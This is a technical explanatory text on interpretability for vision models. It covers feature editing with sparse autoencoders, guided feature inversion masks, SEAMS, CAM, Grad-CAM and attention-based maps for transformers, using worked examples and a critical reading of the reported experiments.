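With an activation of 2, setting $\gamma$ to 0 subtracts $2w_k$, which removes the feature, and setting $\gamma$ to 4 adds $6w_k$. Adding only this change to the original token keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction errors out of the edited token. The edit applies only to the patches where the feature is most active, with enough patches included to cover 80% of its total activation. The edited tokens then pass through the rest of the vision model, and a pretrained decoder turns the result into an image. One feature seemed to represent pale tails, but it could also have represented the tail's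 pose or a bird in flight. Raising its activation made the tail feathers whiter.

Gu and colleagues tested whether such pictures help predict a feature's activation. They chose 1,000 features for each combination of model and dataset, and five pairs of photographs per feature. The two photographs in a pair had similar codes overall but very different activations of the feature. They gave the language model GPT-5.6-Terra an explanation of the feature and asked it to pick the photograph with the higher activation. The table gives its accuracy for DINOv3 on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, and on ImageNet.

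| Explanation | NABirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with high activation | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| The same, plus edited pictures | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Photographs with high and low activation | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus edited pictures | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The edited pictures improved on highly activating photographs alone in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, including those with NABirds. The exception was ImageNet with DINOv3, where they caused a loss of 3.3 points. Gu and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's broad categories make the task easier without the edits, but that could explain only a small gain, not a loss. The sparse autoencoder for that combination also had the largest reconstruction error of the four trained on DINOv3, so its features may be less clean.

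Photographs with low activation helped more than the edited pictures did in every combination, and they need no decoder. Adding the edited pictures to them usually helped by a further 0.4 to 1.8 points.

Gu and colleagues also fed the edited pictures back into the vision model to check whether the feature had changed as intended. Single patch features moved in the right direction only 64.4% of the time. The figure was 87.0% for features of DINOv3's class token, which they control indirectly by changing many patch features at once. So even if a person can see a clear change in the picture, the model's feature may not have changed as intended.

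## How to find which parts of an image a layer keeps

A reconstruction suggests what a layer has kept of a photograph, but not which pixels that information came from. The obvious way to find out is to compare the reconstruction $x^*$ with the photograph $x_a$ pixel by pixel. Du and colleagues consider the relative difference,

$$s = \frac{x_a - x^*}{x_a},$$

and reject it because the map is too noisy. Neighbouring pixels with much the same colour and texture can get very different scores. Part of the trouble is the division. If two dark neighbours have the values 0.02 and 0.04 and the reconstruction gives both of them 0.05, their scores are −1.5 and −0.25. Subtraction alone would not be much better, because a free-pixel search can move things. If the reconstruction shows a bird's leg a few pixels too far to the left, the difference is large in both places, although the layer kept the leg.

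### Searching for a mask instead of an image

*Guided feature inversion* avoids this by taking all the detail from the photograph itself. The search chooses a mask $m$, with one weight between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and blends the photograph with an uninformative background image $p$:

$$\Phi(x_a, m) = x_a \odot m + p \odot (1 - m).$$

A weight of 1 shows the original pixel and a weight of 0 shows the background. The search can't draw a new eye or move a leg. It looks for the mask that minimises

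$$\big\| f^{l_0}(\Phi(x_a, m)) - f^{l_0}(x_a) \big\|^2 + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} m_i ,$$

where $l_0$ is the layer under study and $d$ is the number of weights. The first term is the code error from ordinary inversion. It is zero if the mask keeps the whole photograph, so the second term charges for the area that the mask keeps.

Suppose an image has three pixels, all with the value 1. The first shows animal A, the second animal B and the third some background. The layer's code is $(x_1, x_2)$, so the layer ignores the third pixel. With $p = 0$ everywhere, the blend equals the mask, and with $\alpha = 0.6$ the objective is

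$$(1 - m_1)^2 + (1 - m_2)^2 + 0.2\,(m_1 + m_2 + m_3).$$

The best mask, (0.9, 0.9, 0), keeps both animals and drops the background. Its total is 0.38, compared with 0.6 for keeping everything and 2 for keeping nothing.

The weights are 0.9 instead of 1 only because of the area penalty. They equal $1 - \alpha/6$, so they drop to 0.5 at $\alpha = 3$ and the mask is empty for $\alpha \ge 6$, although the layer encodes both animals perfectly throughout. For a fixed $\alpha$, the weights do give some information about the layer. If the code were $(2x_1, x_2)$, the first weight would rise to 0.975.

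A pixel can also drop out of the mask because another pixel makes it redundant. If the code were $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the best masks would be (0.9, 0, 0) and (0, 0.9, 0), each with only one animal, and which one the method found would depend on its starting point. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) shows the same behaviour in SEAMS, a newer masking method. In photographs with several objects of one class, such as a basket of strawberries, its masks tend to keep only one or a few of them. Such a mask marks enough pixels to reproduce the code but may leave out others that influence it.

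### Choosing the background and the layer

The mask depends on the background as well as the layer. If $p$ were 0.5 at animal B's pixel instead of 0, hiding that pixel would change the code by half as much, and its weight would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. If $p$ were 1 there, hiding the pixel would not change the code and its weight would be 0, so a grey animal can be missing from the mask when the background is grey.

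Du and colleagues consider three backgrounds: the average colour of ImageNet, random noise, and a blurred copy of the photograph, which they use in their experiments. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, had already found that a constant colour or noise makes it easier for the search to exploit quirks of the network, because both allow sharp contrasts. With a constant colour, one mask that should have removed a pole produced unnatural shapes in the sky instead.

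A blurred copy of a photograph still contains its broad shapes and colours, which the network can use. To measure how much this matters, Trędowicz and colleagues fitted masks with a background made mostly of blur, then filled the hidden area with either blur or plain grey. For masks fitted to a network's vector for the whole image, the cosine similarity to the original vector averaged 0.918 with blur and 0.740 with grey over ten images. For a mask fitted to the probability of "spaniel", the probability was 93% with blur and 34% with grey. They see the drop with grey as a measure of how much the masks rely on the blurred context, not as a failure of the search. That is fair, but people usually look at such a mask over black or grey, where it seems to show everything the network needs.

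Masking the code instead of the image avoids the need to choose a background image. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) removes information inside the network by replacing each entry $R_i$ of a feature map with $\lambda_i R_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is noise. The later layers may then receive codes that no image would produce, so the problem of unnatural inputs now occurs deeper in the network.

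The choice of layer determines how selective the mask can be. An early layer keeps nearly all of the photograph, so a mask that reproduces its code must keep nearly all of it too. Du and colleagues therefore match a late layer, but stop at the last pooling layer because inversions from the fully connected layers lose an object's position. That reason is weaker for a mask, which only uncovers pixels already in the right place, than for an inversion that has to generate the image. SEAMS, for example, can match a transformer's class token, a single vector with no positions, and still produces compact masks around objects.

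### Building the mask from channels

For an image 224 pixels wide, a free mask has 50,176 weights. The search can use that freedom to produce scattered, noisy patches that match the code but show no recognisable object. In preliminary experiments, Du and colleagues found that penalties such as total variation helped only a little, because they simply smoothed the result. They decided to build the mask from the channels of a late convolutional layer $l_1$:

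$$m = \sum_i \omega_i\, f_i^{l_1}(x_a), \qquad \omega_i \ge 0 .$$

Here $f_i^{l_1}(x_a)$ is the map that channel $i$ computes for the photograph. Late channels often respond to meaningful parts such as faces, and their maps show roughly where those parts are. The search now only has to find one weight per channel. The penalty $\gamma \|\omega\|_1$ on those weights replaces the penalty on area.

For VGG-19, the layer to match is pool5, whose code has 512 channels of 7 by 7. The mask comes from conv5_4, the convolutional layer just before it, which has 512 channels of 14 by 14. The procedure is as follows:

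1. Blur the photograph with a radius of 11 to get $p$, and set every $\omega_i$ to 0.1.
2. Add up the weighted channels to get a 14-by-14 mask.
3. Subtract the mask's lowest value and divide by its range, so that its values run from 0 to 1. Enlarge it to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation.
4. Blend the photograph with $p$ and run the blend through the network as far as pool5.
5. Compute the code error plus $\gamma \|\omega\|_1$, with $\gamma = 10$.
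6. Update the weights with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.01, and set any negative weight to zero.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for 10 iterations.

Du and colleagues chose these settings based on results from part of the ImageNet training set. A second stage of 70 iterations, described in the next section, then makes the mask specific to one class. Both stages together took about 8 seconds per photograph.

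In the three-pixel example, suppose one channel has the map (4, 0, 0) and another has (0, 2, 0). With a weight of 0.1 on each, the sum is (0.4, 0.2, 0) and the normalised mask is (1, 0.5, 0), which gives a code error of 0.25. Raising the second weight to 0.2 gives (0.4, 0.4, 0), which normalises to (1, 1, 0) and matches the code exactly.

On real photographs, the first stage picked out all the main objects, such as both a hound and a zebra, but in a photograph of several cars it mostly highlighted the central one. Du and colleagues say one car is enough for the network to classify the image. That can't fully explain the result, because this stage doesn't use the class scores, and pool5 has separate entries for the positions of the other cars. An imperfect match after 10 iterations is at least as likely an explanation.

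Channel masks are also limited because they give each channel one weight for all positions, which more iterations would not change. If a channel responds to both a zebra and a patch of grass, the mask has to reveal both or neither, unless other channels compensate. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau studied this problem in class activation maps, which also add up weighted channels (*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, 2024). They trained a version of VGG16 whose first fully connected layer ignores the lower 9 of the 14 rows in each channel, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, cannot affect the prediction. Most of the methods they tested still highlighted objects there.

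A pure inversion mask would also highlight those objects, correctly, because the last convolutional layer of that network encodes the bottom of the image. The next layer is the first to discard that information.

### What normalisation does to the sparsity penalty

The normalisation in step 3 undermines the penalty on $\omega$. Du and colleagues say this penalty ensures that very few channels have non-zero weights, because one or a few parts are usually enough to depict an object. But multiplying all the weights by the same positive number scales the sum of the channels equally, and dividing by the range cancels that scaling. In the example, weights of (0.1, 0.2) and (0.05, 0.1) both give the mask (1, 1, 0), but the penalty is 3 for the first pair and 1.5 for the second.

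The search can therefore lower the penalty without changing the mask or using fewer channels. At the start, 512 weights of 0.1 give a penalty of 512. Shrinking them all to 0.01 cuts it to 51.2 and leaves the mask unchanged. Any mixture of channels, sparse or dense, can have a penalty arbitrarily close to zero, but not exactly zero, because the normalisation would then divide zero by zero.

Some weights may still end at zero because of how the search proceeds. The penalty pushes every weight down by the same amount, not in the same proportion, so the weights of the channels that do least to reduce the code error can reach zero first. If a weight's gradient stays constant, Adam moves the weight by about the learning rate at each step. Ten steps of 0.01 would bring a weight from 0.1 to zero, while five would leave it at 0.05. Any sparsity therefore depends on the starting value, the learning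 rate and the number of steps, and the paper doesn't report how many weights ended at zero. The mask can still match the code well, but the penalty is no reason to believe that only a few channels matter.

Network training has a similar effect. Van Laarhoven showed in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) that when normalisation cancels the scale of a network's weights, penalising their size raises the effective learning rate rather than simplifying the network. The same step changes smaller weights by a larger proportion. Here, a step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10% but a weight of 0.02 by 50%, so the mask can become less stable as the weights shrink.

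The new objective also has no penalty on the mask's area. Normalisation forces the mask's highest value to 1 and its lowest to 0, but this doesn't make the mask small. Only the original version, with a free mask, favours a small region.

There are several ways to restore a penalty's effect. *DeepHoyer* (2019), a method for making networks sparser, uses a measure that doesn't depend on scale:

$$\frac{\sum_i |\omega_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i \omega_i^2}} .$$

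This is 1.34 for both (0.1, 0.2) and (0.05, 0.1), and falls to 1 only if a single weight is non-zero. In SEAMS, the penalty applies to a separate number, the budget $b$, which enters after the normalisation. The search adjusts non-negative values $u$, one for each pixel, and computes

$$m = \text{clip}\!\left(b\,\frac{u}{\text{mean}(u)},\; 0,\; 1\right).$$

If $u$ is (3, 3, 0), a budget of 0.4 gives the mask (0.6, 0.6, 0). Doubling $u$ leaves the mask unchanged, while lowering the budget to 0.2 halves it, so the only way to reduce the penalty is to keep less of the image.

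Fixing the scale isn't enough by itself. *Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres and colleagues, 2023) also fits channel weights for each photograph, but passes them through a softmax so that they add up to 1. An $\ell_1$ penalty on these weights would be constant and have no effect, and Opti-CAM doesn't use one.

### Masks learned from the class score alone

Opti-CAM fits its mask to a class score instead of a code, as Fong and Vedaldi had done in 2017. In one version of their method, the search looks for a small region that keeps the score $f_c$ of a class high:

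$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \|m\|_1 - f_c\big(\Phi(x_a, m)\big).$$

Another version searches for the smallest region whose removal makes the score drop sharply. If the score for animal A's class is $x_1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the first version gives the mask (1, 0, 0), which removes animal B even though the layer encodes it just as well as animal A.

A mask optimised only to lower the network's score for an object can do so in many ways that don't hide the object. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask formed structured swirls along the rim of a cup, which stopped the network from recognising the cup without properly hiding it. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi learn a coarse mask of 28 by 28 weights, enlarge and blur it, add a total variation penalty and shift the image at random during the search. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025)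 continues this approach and extends it to text.

Du and colleagues argue that matching an internal layer makes such artefacts less likely. Their mask has to reproduce the 25,088 numbers of pool5, which is much less likely to happen by accident than reproducing one score. But the feature adversaries of Sabour and colleagues match internal codes with almost invisible changes, so an internal target alone doesn't rule out artefacts. Building the mask from channels probably provides much of the protection, because a weighted sum of 14-by-14 maps can't produce fine patterns. Du and colleagues don't report a test that changes the target and the form of the mask separately.

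Both approaches also require choosing how to trade area against accuracy. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, argue that the terms of such an objective have no common unit, so masks made with different settings are hard to compare. They fix the area, find the best mask of that size, and repeat this for areas from 5% to 80% of the image. In the three-pixel example, applying this method to the code with an area of two thirds gives the mask (1, 1, 0) with no error. An area of one third leaves out one of the animals and gives an error of 1. These results are easier to interpret than weights of 0.9, but each area requires its own search. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi also apply masks to the channels of a layer, then use feature inversion to show what the selected channels contain.

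### A test on salient objects

Du and colleagues tested the first stage on MSRA-B, a set of 5,000 photographs in which people have outlined the most prominent object, whatever its category. From each mask, they selected the pixels with values above twice the mask's mean. They measured precision, the share of selected pixels that belong to the object, and recall, the share of the object's pixels that were selected. They also computed the average difference between the unthresholded mask and the human outline.

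The masks did slightly better than two of the six comparison methods, one from 2011 and one from 2012. Du and colleagues call this comparable with the state of the art, which is generous, since the other four methods date from 2009 to 2015. The result is still respectable for a network trained without outlines, with no tuning on these photographs and no clean-up of the masks.

The test is weak evidence about the layer, whether a mask scores well or badly. A classifier may keep the water around a boat because water helps to identify boats, and a mask that accurately included the water would then lose precision. A mask could also score well just by following whatever stands out in a photograph, and so show little about the network. The threshold is also a problem for large objects, because if the mask's mean exceeds 0.5, twice the mean is more than 1 and no pixel passes.

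### Newer masks for internal representations

*RELAX* (2021) studies a representation without using gradients. It masks the image at random many times and measures how similar each masked image's representation is to the original one. A pixel scores highly if the representation tends to stay similar when that pixel is visible. If an image contains two animals and either is enough to preserve the representation, RELAX can score both highly because it averages over many masks, whereas a search for a small mask keeps only one.

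SEAMS, from July 2026, is closer to guided inversion. It searches for a mask that preserves a chosen output, which can be the vector for the whole image, the separate token vectors or a class probability. It fills the hidden area with a mixture of blur and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph, which makes the search less likely to rely on leftover colours and textures. It also rotates, crops and recolours the resulting image at random, so the mask has to work for more than one arrangement of pixels. A run of 2,000 steps takes about 40 seconds per image.

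The table gives averages over ten photographs for ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer. The budget is roughly the share of the image that the mask keeps. The last column gives the cosine similarity to the original vectors or, for the class, the remaining probability. Both are measured with a blurred background.

| Output to preserve | Budget | How well the mask preserves it |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for the whole image | 8.6% | 0.918 |
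| Token vectors | 6.3% | 0.689 |
| Class probability | 1.7% | 0.934 |

Preserving a class probability takes much less of the image than preserving the vector the network computes it from. Preserving the token vectors seems to take less of the image than preserving the whole-image vector, but the mask also preserves the token vectors much less well, so the two amounts aren't comparable.

Trędowicz and colleagues repeated the search with different random seeds and found correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 between masks for the same network. The correlations between masks for ViT-S/16 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny were only 0.27 to 0.33, so most of the difference comes from the networks rather than chance. But the strongly marked areas from two runs on the same network overlapped by only 52% to 62% of their combined area, so the exact edges of a single mask are unreliable.

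*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) trains a second network to produce the masks, which avoids a separate search for each new image. One of its five loss terms keeps the representation of the masked image close to that of the original, and two others make the mask sparse and smooth. The classifier trains at the same time and learns to classify both masked and whole images. The masks therefore describe a classifier that has adapted to them, and may not apply to one trained beforehand in the usual way.

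Building masks from a layer's own activation maps, as guided inversion does, is risky for transformers. Self-attention mixes information from the whole image, so a feature can be active at one patch because of what another patch shows. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced the activations of sparse autoencoder features in CLIP back to the input patches that caused them, which often differed from the patches where the features were most active. One feature that seemed to respond to an open mouth also needed eyes and a nose, so it represented a roaring face. When they inserted patches into an image one by one, the patches found by tracing restored a feature's activation more effectively than the most active patches did.

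## How to restrict the explanation to one class

In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the first-stage mask of guided feature inversion covers both animals. The objective for this mask compares codes at pool5, before VGG-19's fully connected layers compute the class scores. The photograph's pool5 code is the same whichever animal is being explained, so nothing in the objective excludes either animal. To explain a single class, Du and colleagues add a second stage that also uses the later layers.

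### A class-dependent objective

The second stage tests two images. One is the blend $\Phi(x_a, m)$, which shows the part of the photograph that the mask keeps. The other is the complement,

$$\Phi_{bg}(x_a, m) = x_a \odot (1 - m) + p \odot m,$$

which shows what the mask hides and covers the rest with background. If $f_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$, the search minimises

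$$-f_c\big(\Phi(x_a, m)\big) + \lambda\, f_c\big(\Phi_{bg}(x_a, m)\big) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} m_i .$$

The first term decreases as the probability of class $c$ on the kept part rises. The second decreases as that probability on the complement falls, and the third penalizes the area the mask keeps.

In the three-pixel image of animal A, animal B and background, let the score for animal A's class be $x_1$, and use it in place of the probability. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.6$, the objective is

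$$-m_1 + (1 - m_1) + 0.2\,(m_1 + m_2 + m_3).$$

Raising $m_1$ by 0.1 lowers the two score terms by 0.2 in total and adds 0.02 to the area term, so $m_1$ goes to 1. Raising $m_2$ or $m_3$ only increases the area term, so both go to 0. The best mask is (1, 0, 0), with a total of −0.8, compared with −0.44 for the first-stage mask, (0.9, 0.9, 0).

Either score term alone would give the same mask here, because all the evidence for the class is in one pixel. Suppose instead that the first two pixels show the head and body of one animal, and that either is enough to recognise it, so the score is $\max(x_1, x_2)$. Without the complement term, the search keeps the head or the body but not both. The complement term penalises leaving either one in the complement, so the best mask becomes (1, 1, 0).

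Suppose the network needs both parts, so the score is $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Without the term for the kept part, the search again marks only one part, such as the head, since removing it brings the complement's score to zero. But the head alone also scores zero, so the marked region would not be enough for the network to recognise the animal. With both terms, the best mask is again (1, 1, 0).

Fong and Vedaldi used the two score terms in separate versions of their method. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) combines them in a general objective and calls the two targets the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region.

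In the three-pixel example, only the area penalty removes animal B, because the score for animal A does not depend on animal B. Softmax probabilities add a second reason to remove animal B, since hiding it lowers its class score and so raises the probability of animal A.

VGG-19 gave the photograph of the elephant and the zebra a probability of 95.3% for "African elephant" and 0.2% for "zebra". The second stage produced a separate mask for each animal, concentrated on the elephant's head, ears and trunk and on the zebra's striped body. Du and colleagues point out that people use the same features. The zebra result shows that a class can have a clear mask even when the network assigns it a very low probability.

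### Seventy more steps

As in the first stage, the mask is a weighted sum of channels from conv5_4, and a penalty $\delta\|\omega\|_1$ on the channel weights replaces the penalty on area. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start from the channel weights $\omega$ that the first stage found, with a learning rate of 0.01.
2. Build the mask, normalise it and enlarge it, as before.
3. Make the kept image and the complement with the blurred background, and run both through the whole network.
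4. Compute the objective with $\lambda = \delta = 1$.
5. Update the weights with Adam and set any negative weight to zero.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 70 iterations, halving the learning rate every 10.

Normalisation cancels the overall scale of the weights, so the penalty on them has little direct effect on the mask here too. Competition between the class probabilities is probably the main reason other objects are removed.

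The second stage can change the mask completely, although Du and colleagues describe it as fine-tuning. The first stage starts every weight at 0.1 and can move it by about 0.1, so each weight ends between 0 and 0.2. In the second stage, a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about 0.1 in the first ten steps, 0.05 in the next ten, and so on, for a total of about 0.2. That is enough to remove almost any channel or bring back one that the first stage dropped.

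The second objective also has no inversion error, so the mask does not have to reproduce the pool5 code. The final map therefore shows which pixels support a class, and only the first-stage map shows what the layer keeps. Du and colleagues do not report how the second stage performs from an ordinary starting point, so it is unclear how much the inversion contributes to the final result.

### CAM and Grad-CAM

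There are much cheaper ways to choose the channel weights. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced *class activation mapping*, or CAM, for networks that end in a particular way. The last convolutional layer produces channels $A^k$, the network adds up (or averages) each channel over its positions, and one linear layer turns the results into class scores. The score for class $c$ is then

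$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} \underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}}_{M_c(i,j)} ,$$

where $w_k^c$ is the classifier's own weight for channel $k$. Swapping the order of the sums gives the map $M_c$, which divides the score exactly among the positions.

If two channels have maps (4, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), and their weights for animal A are 1 and −0.5, their weighted sum is the map (4, −1, 0). Its entries add up to the class score, 3. The value at animal B's position is negative because it lowers animal A's score.

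The division is exact for the last convolutional layer but not for the pixels. To display the map, one enlarges it to the size of the photograph and assumes that each position describes the pixels beneath it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this assumption "a huge leap of trust", though it has some basis because convolutions roughly preserve position.

CAM also requires changes to most classifiers. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, added a new convolutional layer and trained the networks further. Classification error usually rose by 1 to 2 percentage points, but for AlexNet it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%. The map therefore explains the modified network, which may not use the same evidence as the original.

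Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by replacing the classifier's weights with average gradients:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions. For a network that CAM can handle, the gradient of the score with respect to a channel is proportional to that channel's classifier weight, so the two methods give the same map up to scale and the ReLU. The ReLU keeps only positive evidence, which turns (4, −1, 0) into (4, 0, 0). Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too.

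Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues compared it with CAM on ImageNet, using a different version of VGG-16 for each method. A prediction counted as correct only if the class and the box around the object were right. Grad-CAM's error was 56.5%, against 57.2% for CAM, but its network classified more images correctly (69.6% against 66.6%). Among correctly classified images, the box was right for about 62% with Grad-CAM and 64% with CAM. Grad-CAM's small lead therefore came from keeping the more accurate classifier rather than from producing better maps.

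Grad-CAM can help explain why a classifier makes mistakes. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using photographs from an image search. The Grad-CAM maps concentrated on faces and hairstyles, and the network often mistook female doctors for nurses. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy on more balanced photographs rose from 82% to 90%.

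### What optimising the weights buys

A gradient describes how the score responds to tiny changes in the channels, which may be very different from how it responds when an object disappears. Suppose the score for animal A is $\min(1, s)$, where $s$ is the sum of the first channel. Since $s$ is 4, a small change leaves the score at 1, so the gradient and the whole Grad-CAM map are zero. An optimised mask can still find the animal, because the complement hides most of it and brings $s$ below 1, where the score does respond. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) review 57 papers on methods like Grad-CAM and list this kind of saturation among the main weaknesses of gradient-based maps. Some alternatives measure the effect of hiding or removing channels, which takes many forward passes.

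Guided inversion makes about 150 forward and backward passes per photograph because each step of the second stage tests two images. These passes take 8 seconds on VGG-19, 6.4 seconds on ResNet-18 and 4.8 seconds on AlexNet.

Du and colleagues tested whether the maps could locate objects in the ImageNet validation set, leaving out 1,762 poorly annotated images. They kept the pixels whose values exceeded a multiple of the map's mean and drew the tightest box around them. The box counted as correct if its overlap with the human-drawn box was more than half of the area the two boxes covered together. They chose the multiple for their own method using 1,000 training images.

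| Method | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| Trained masking network | 36.9% |
| Guided inversion, both stages | 38.2% |
| Gradients | 41.7% |
| Perturbation masks | 43.2% |
| CAM | 48.1% |

*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) introduced the masking network at the top of the table. The network learns from a whole dataset to predict a mask, then needs only one forward pass for each new image. For explaining many images, it is both faster and slightly more accurate at this task.

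Guided inversion's lead over the other methods is less certain than it looks. Du and colleagues took most of the comparison figures from Fong and Vedaldi, who made their own masks mainly for GoogLeNet. Guided inversion used VGG-19, so part of the difference could come from the networks. Fong and Vedaldi's results also include two methods that Du and colleagues left out. Grad-CAM had an error of 47.5%. Excitation backpropagation, which passes a class signal back through the network in proportion to each layer's activations, had an error of 39.0%, only 0.8 points higher than guided inversion's.

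Du and colleagues also report that boxes drawn without any threshold were correct for 49.9% of images, and take this as evidence that the method suppresses the background. But normalisation sets only the lowest value in a mask to zero, so a box around everything above zero probably covers nearly the whole image. Such a box counts as correct whenever the object fills more than half of the image.

The choice of channel layer made a bigger difference than the choice between most of the methods:

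| Layer that supplies the channels | Channel size | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| pool4 | 14 × 14 | 54.0% |
| conv5_3 | 14 × 14 | 49.2% |
| conv5_4 | 14 × 14 | 38.2% |
| pool5 | 7 × 7 | 43.7% |

Du and colleagues explain that channels in later layers correspond more closely to whole objects, but that pooling then makes their positions less precise. This fits the order of the results but doesn't fully explain why two neighbouring layers of the same size, conv5_3 and conv5_4, differ by 11 points. Du and colleagues used the same experimental settings for every layer, so settings that suited conv5_4 may have disadvantaged the others.

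The image region that best explains a class is not always the object itself. For the class "chocolate sauce", one of Fong and Vedaldi's masks highlighted a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Hiding the spoon lowered the class probability more than hiding the jar, apparently because ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars. Zhang and colleagues also found, using their optimised channel weights, that locating objects and explaining a classifier do not always coincide.

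The *pointing game* tests more directly whether a map distinguishes between classes, because Du and colleagues ran it on photographs that can contain several labelled objects. They used the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007 and retrained the last layer of VGG-19 for the dataset's 20 classes. A map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside a box around an object of the chosen class.

| Method | Accuracy |
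|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 0.483 |
| Gradients | 0.531 |
| Guided inversion, both stages | 0.547 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.550 |

On this test, guided inversion does no better than Grad-CAM, though it needs more than a hundred times as many passes. Its advantage on the box test may come from the complement term, which rewards a mask for covering the whole object. The pointing game scores only the highest point, so covering the rest of the object doesn't improve the score.

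The retrained network may also have made the task harder for guided inversion. It gives each class a separate probability, so hiding a dog does not automatically raise the probability of "cat". That removes the competition between classes that helped with the elephant and the zebra.

Du and colleagues used a single photograph of a trailer truck to test the method's resistance to adversarial attacks. The network classified the original correctly with a probability of 95.8%. After an almost invisible change, it classified the photograph as a container ship with a probability of 48.0%, but the mask for "trailer truck" still marked the truck. Selvaraju and colleagues had obtained a similar result with Grad-CAM. They altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner", and the maps for the two animals still highlighted them.

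These examples suggest that the late channels can still encode an object's location after an attack has changed the predicted class. They do not show that either method would resist an attack on the channels themselves, such as the feature adversaries of Sabour and colleagues. A map for the class "trailer truck" also does not explain why the network now predicts a ship.

### Explaining one class against another

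A map for one bird species often highlights the whole bird, because most of the bird's features also support every similar species. Eshghi and colleagues describe Finer-CAM, which explains the difference between two class scores instead of a single score. Suppose one channel responds to wings and another to a red cap, and that the CAM weights are (2, 3) for a red-capped species and (2, 0) for a similar species without the cap. The difference is (0, 3), so the wings drop out of the map and the cap remains. The map depends on the comparison class, and the wings would reappear if that class were a truck.

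TEXTER, a method by Yamauchi and colleagues, explains a class through the units of an intermediate layer instead of a map. It chooses the units by *integrated gradients*, which multiply a unit's activation by the average gradient as the whole code rises from zero to its actual value. This avoids the saturation problem. For example, if the score is $\min(1, z)$ and $z = 4$, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.25 and the unit's contribution is 4 × 0.25 = 1, the full score.

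MACO makes a picture from these units, and TEXTER then converts the picture's code into CLIP's format and finds the closest of about 130 candidate descriptions. For one photograph of a cat, a method that used the code of the whole image returned "cushions", and TEXTER returned "whisker spots". TEXTER can only name features that appear in the candidate descriptions, which language models write, in some cases after seeing the photograph.

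### Class-specific maps for vision transformers

Grad-CAM can be used on a vision transformer by arranging its tokens like convolutional channels. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the usual procedure for a transformer with 196 patches, which is to discard the class token, arrange the other tokens in a 14 by 14 grid, and treat each entry of the token vectors as a channel. Grad-CAM then works as before. But a standard vision transformer classifies from the class token alone, so the final patch tokens have no effect on the scores and their gradients are zero. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, therefore take the gradients at the input to the last block.

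Another approach uses the attention weights, which determine how much information each token takes from every other token. *Attention rollout* adds an identity matrix to each layer's weights, to account for the connection that carries each token forward unchanged, and multiplies the results across layers. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) points out that the result is the same for every class, because the calculation doesn't use any class score.

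Chefer and colleagues make it class-specific by replacing each layer's attention weights with

$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\Big[\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^+\Big].$$

Here $\nabla A^{(b)}$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights in block $b$, and $R^{(b)}$ is the relevance of those weights, computed backward from the class score with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. The plus sign sets negative values to zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the attention heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights. Multiplying these matrices across blocks and taking the row for the class token gives one value per patch. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reproduces a photograph of two dogs for which rollout and Grad-CAM highlighted both dogs when the target was one of them, while this method highlighted the target dog.

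*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) uses only the gradient of a class's score with respect to the attention weights, and sets negative values to zero. For example, if the class token divides its attention equally between an elephant patch and a zebra patch, the weights are $a_1 = a_2 = 0.5$. If the elephant score is $2a_1 - a_2$, its gradient is (2, −1) and the elephant map is (2, 0). If the zebra score is $2a_2 - a_1$, the zebra map is (0, 2). Attention alone gives (0.5, 0.5) for both classes.

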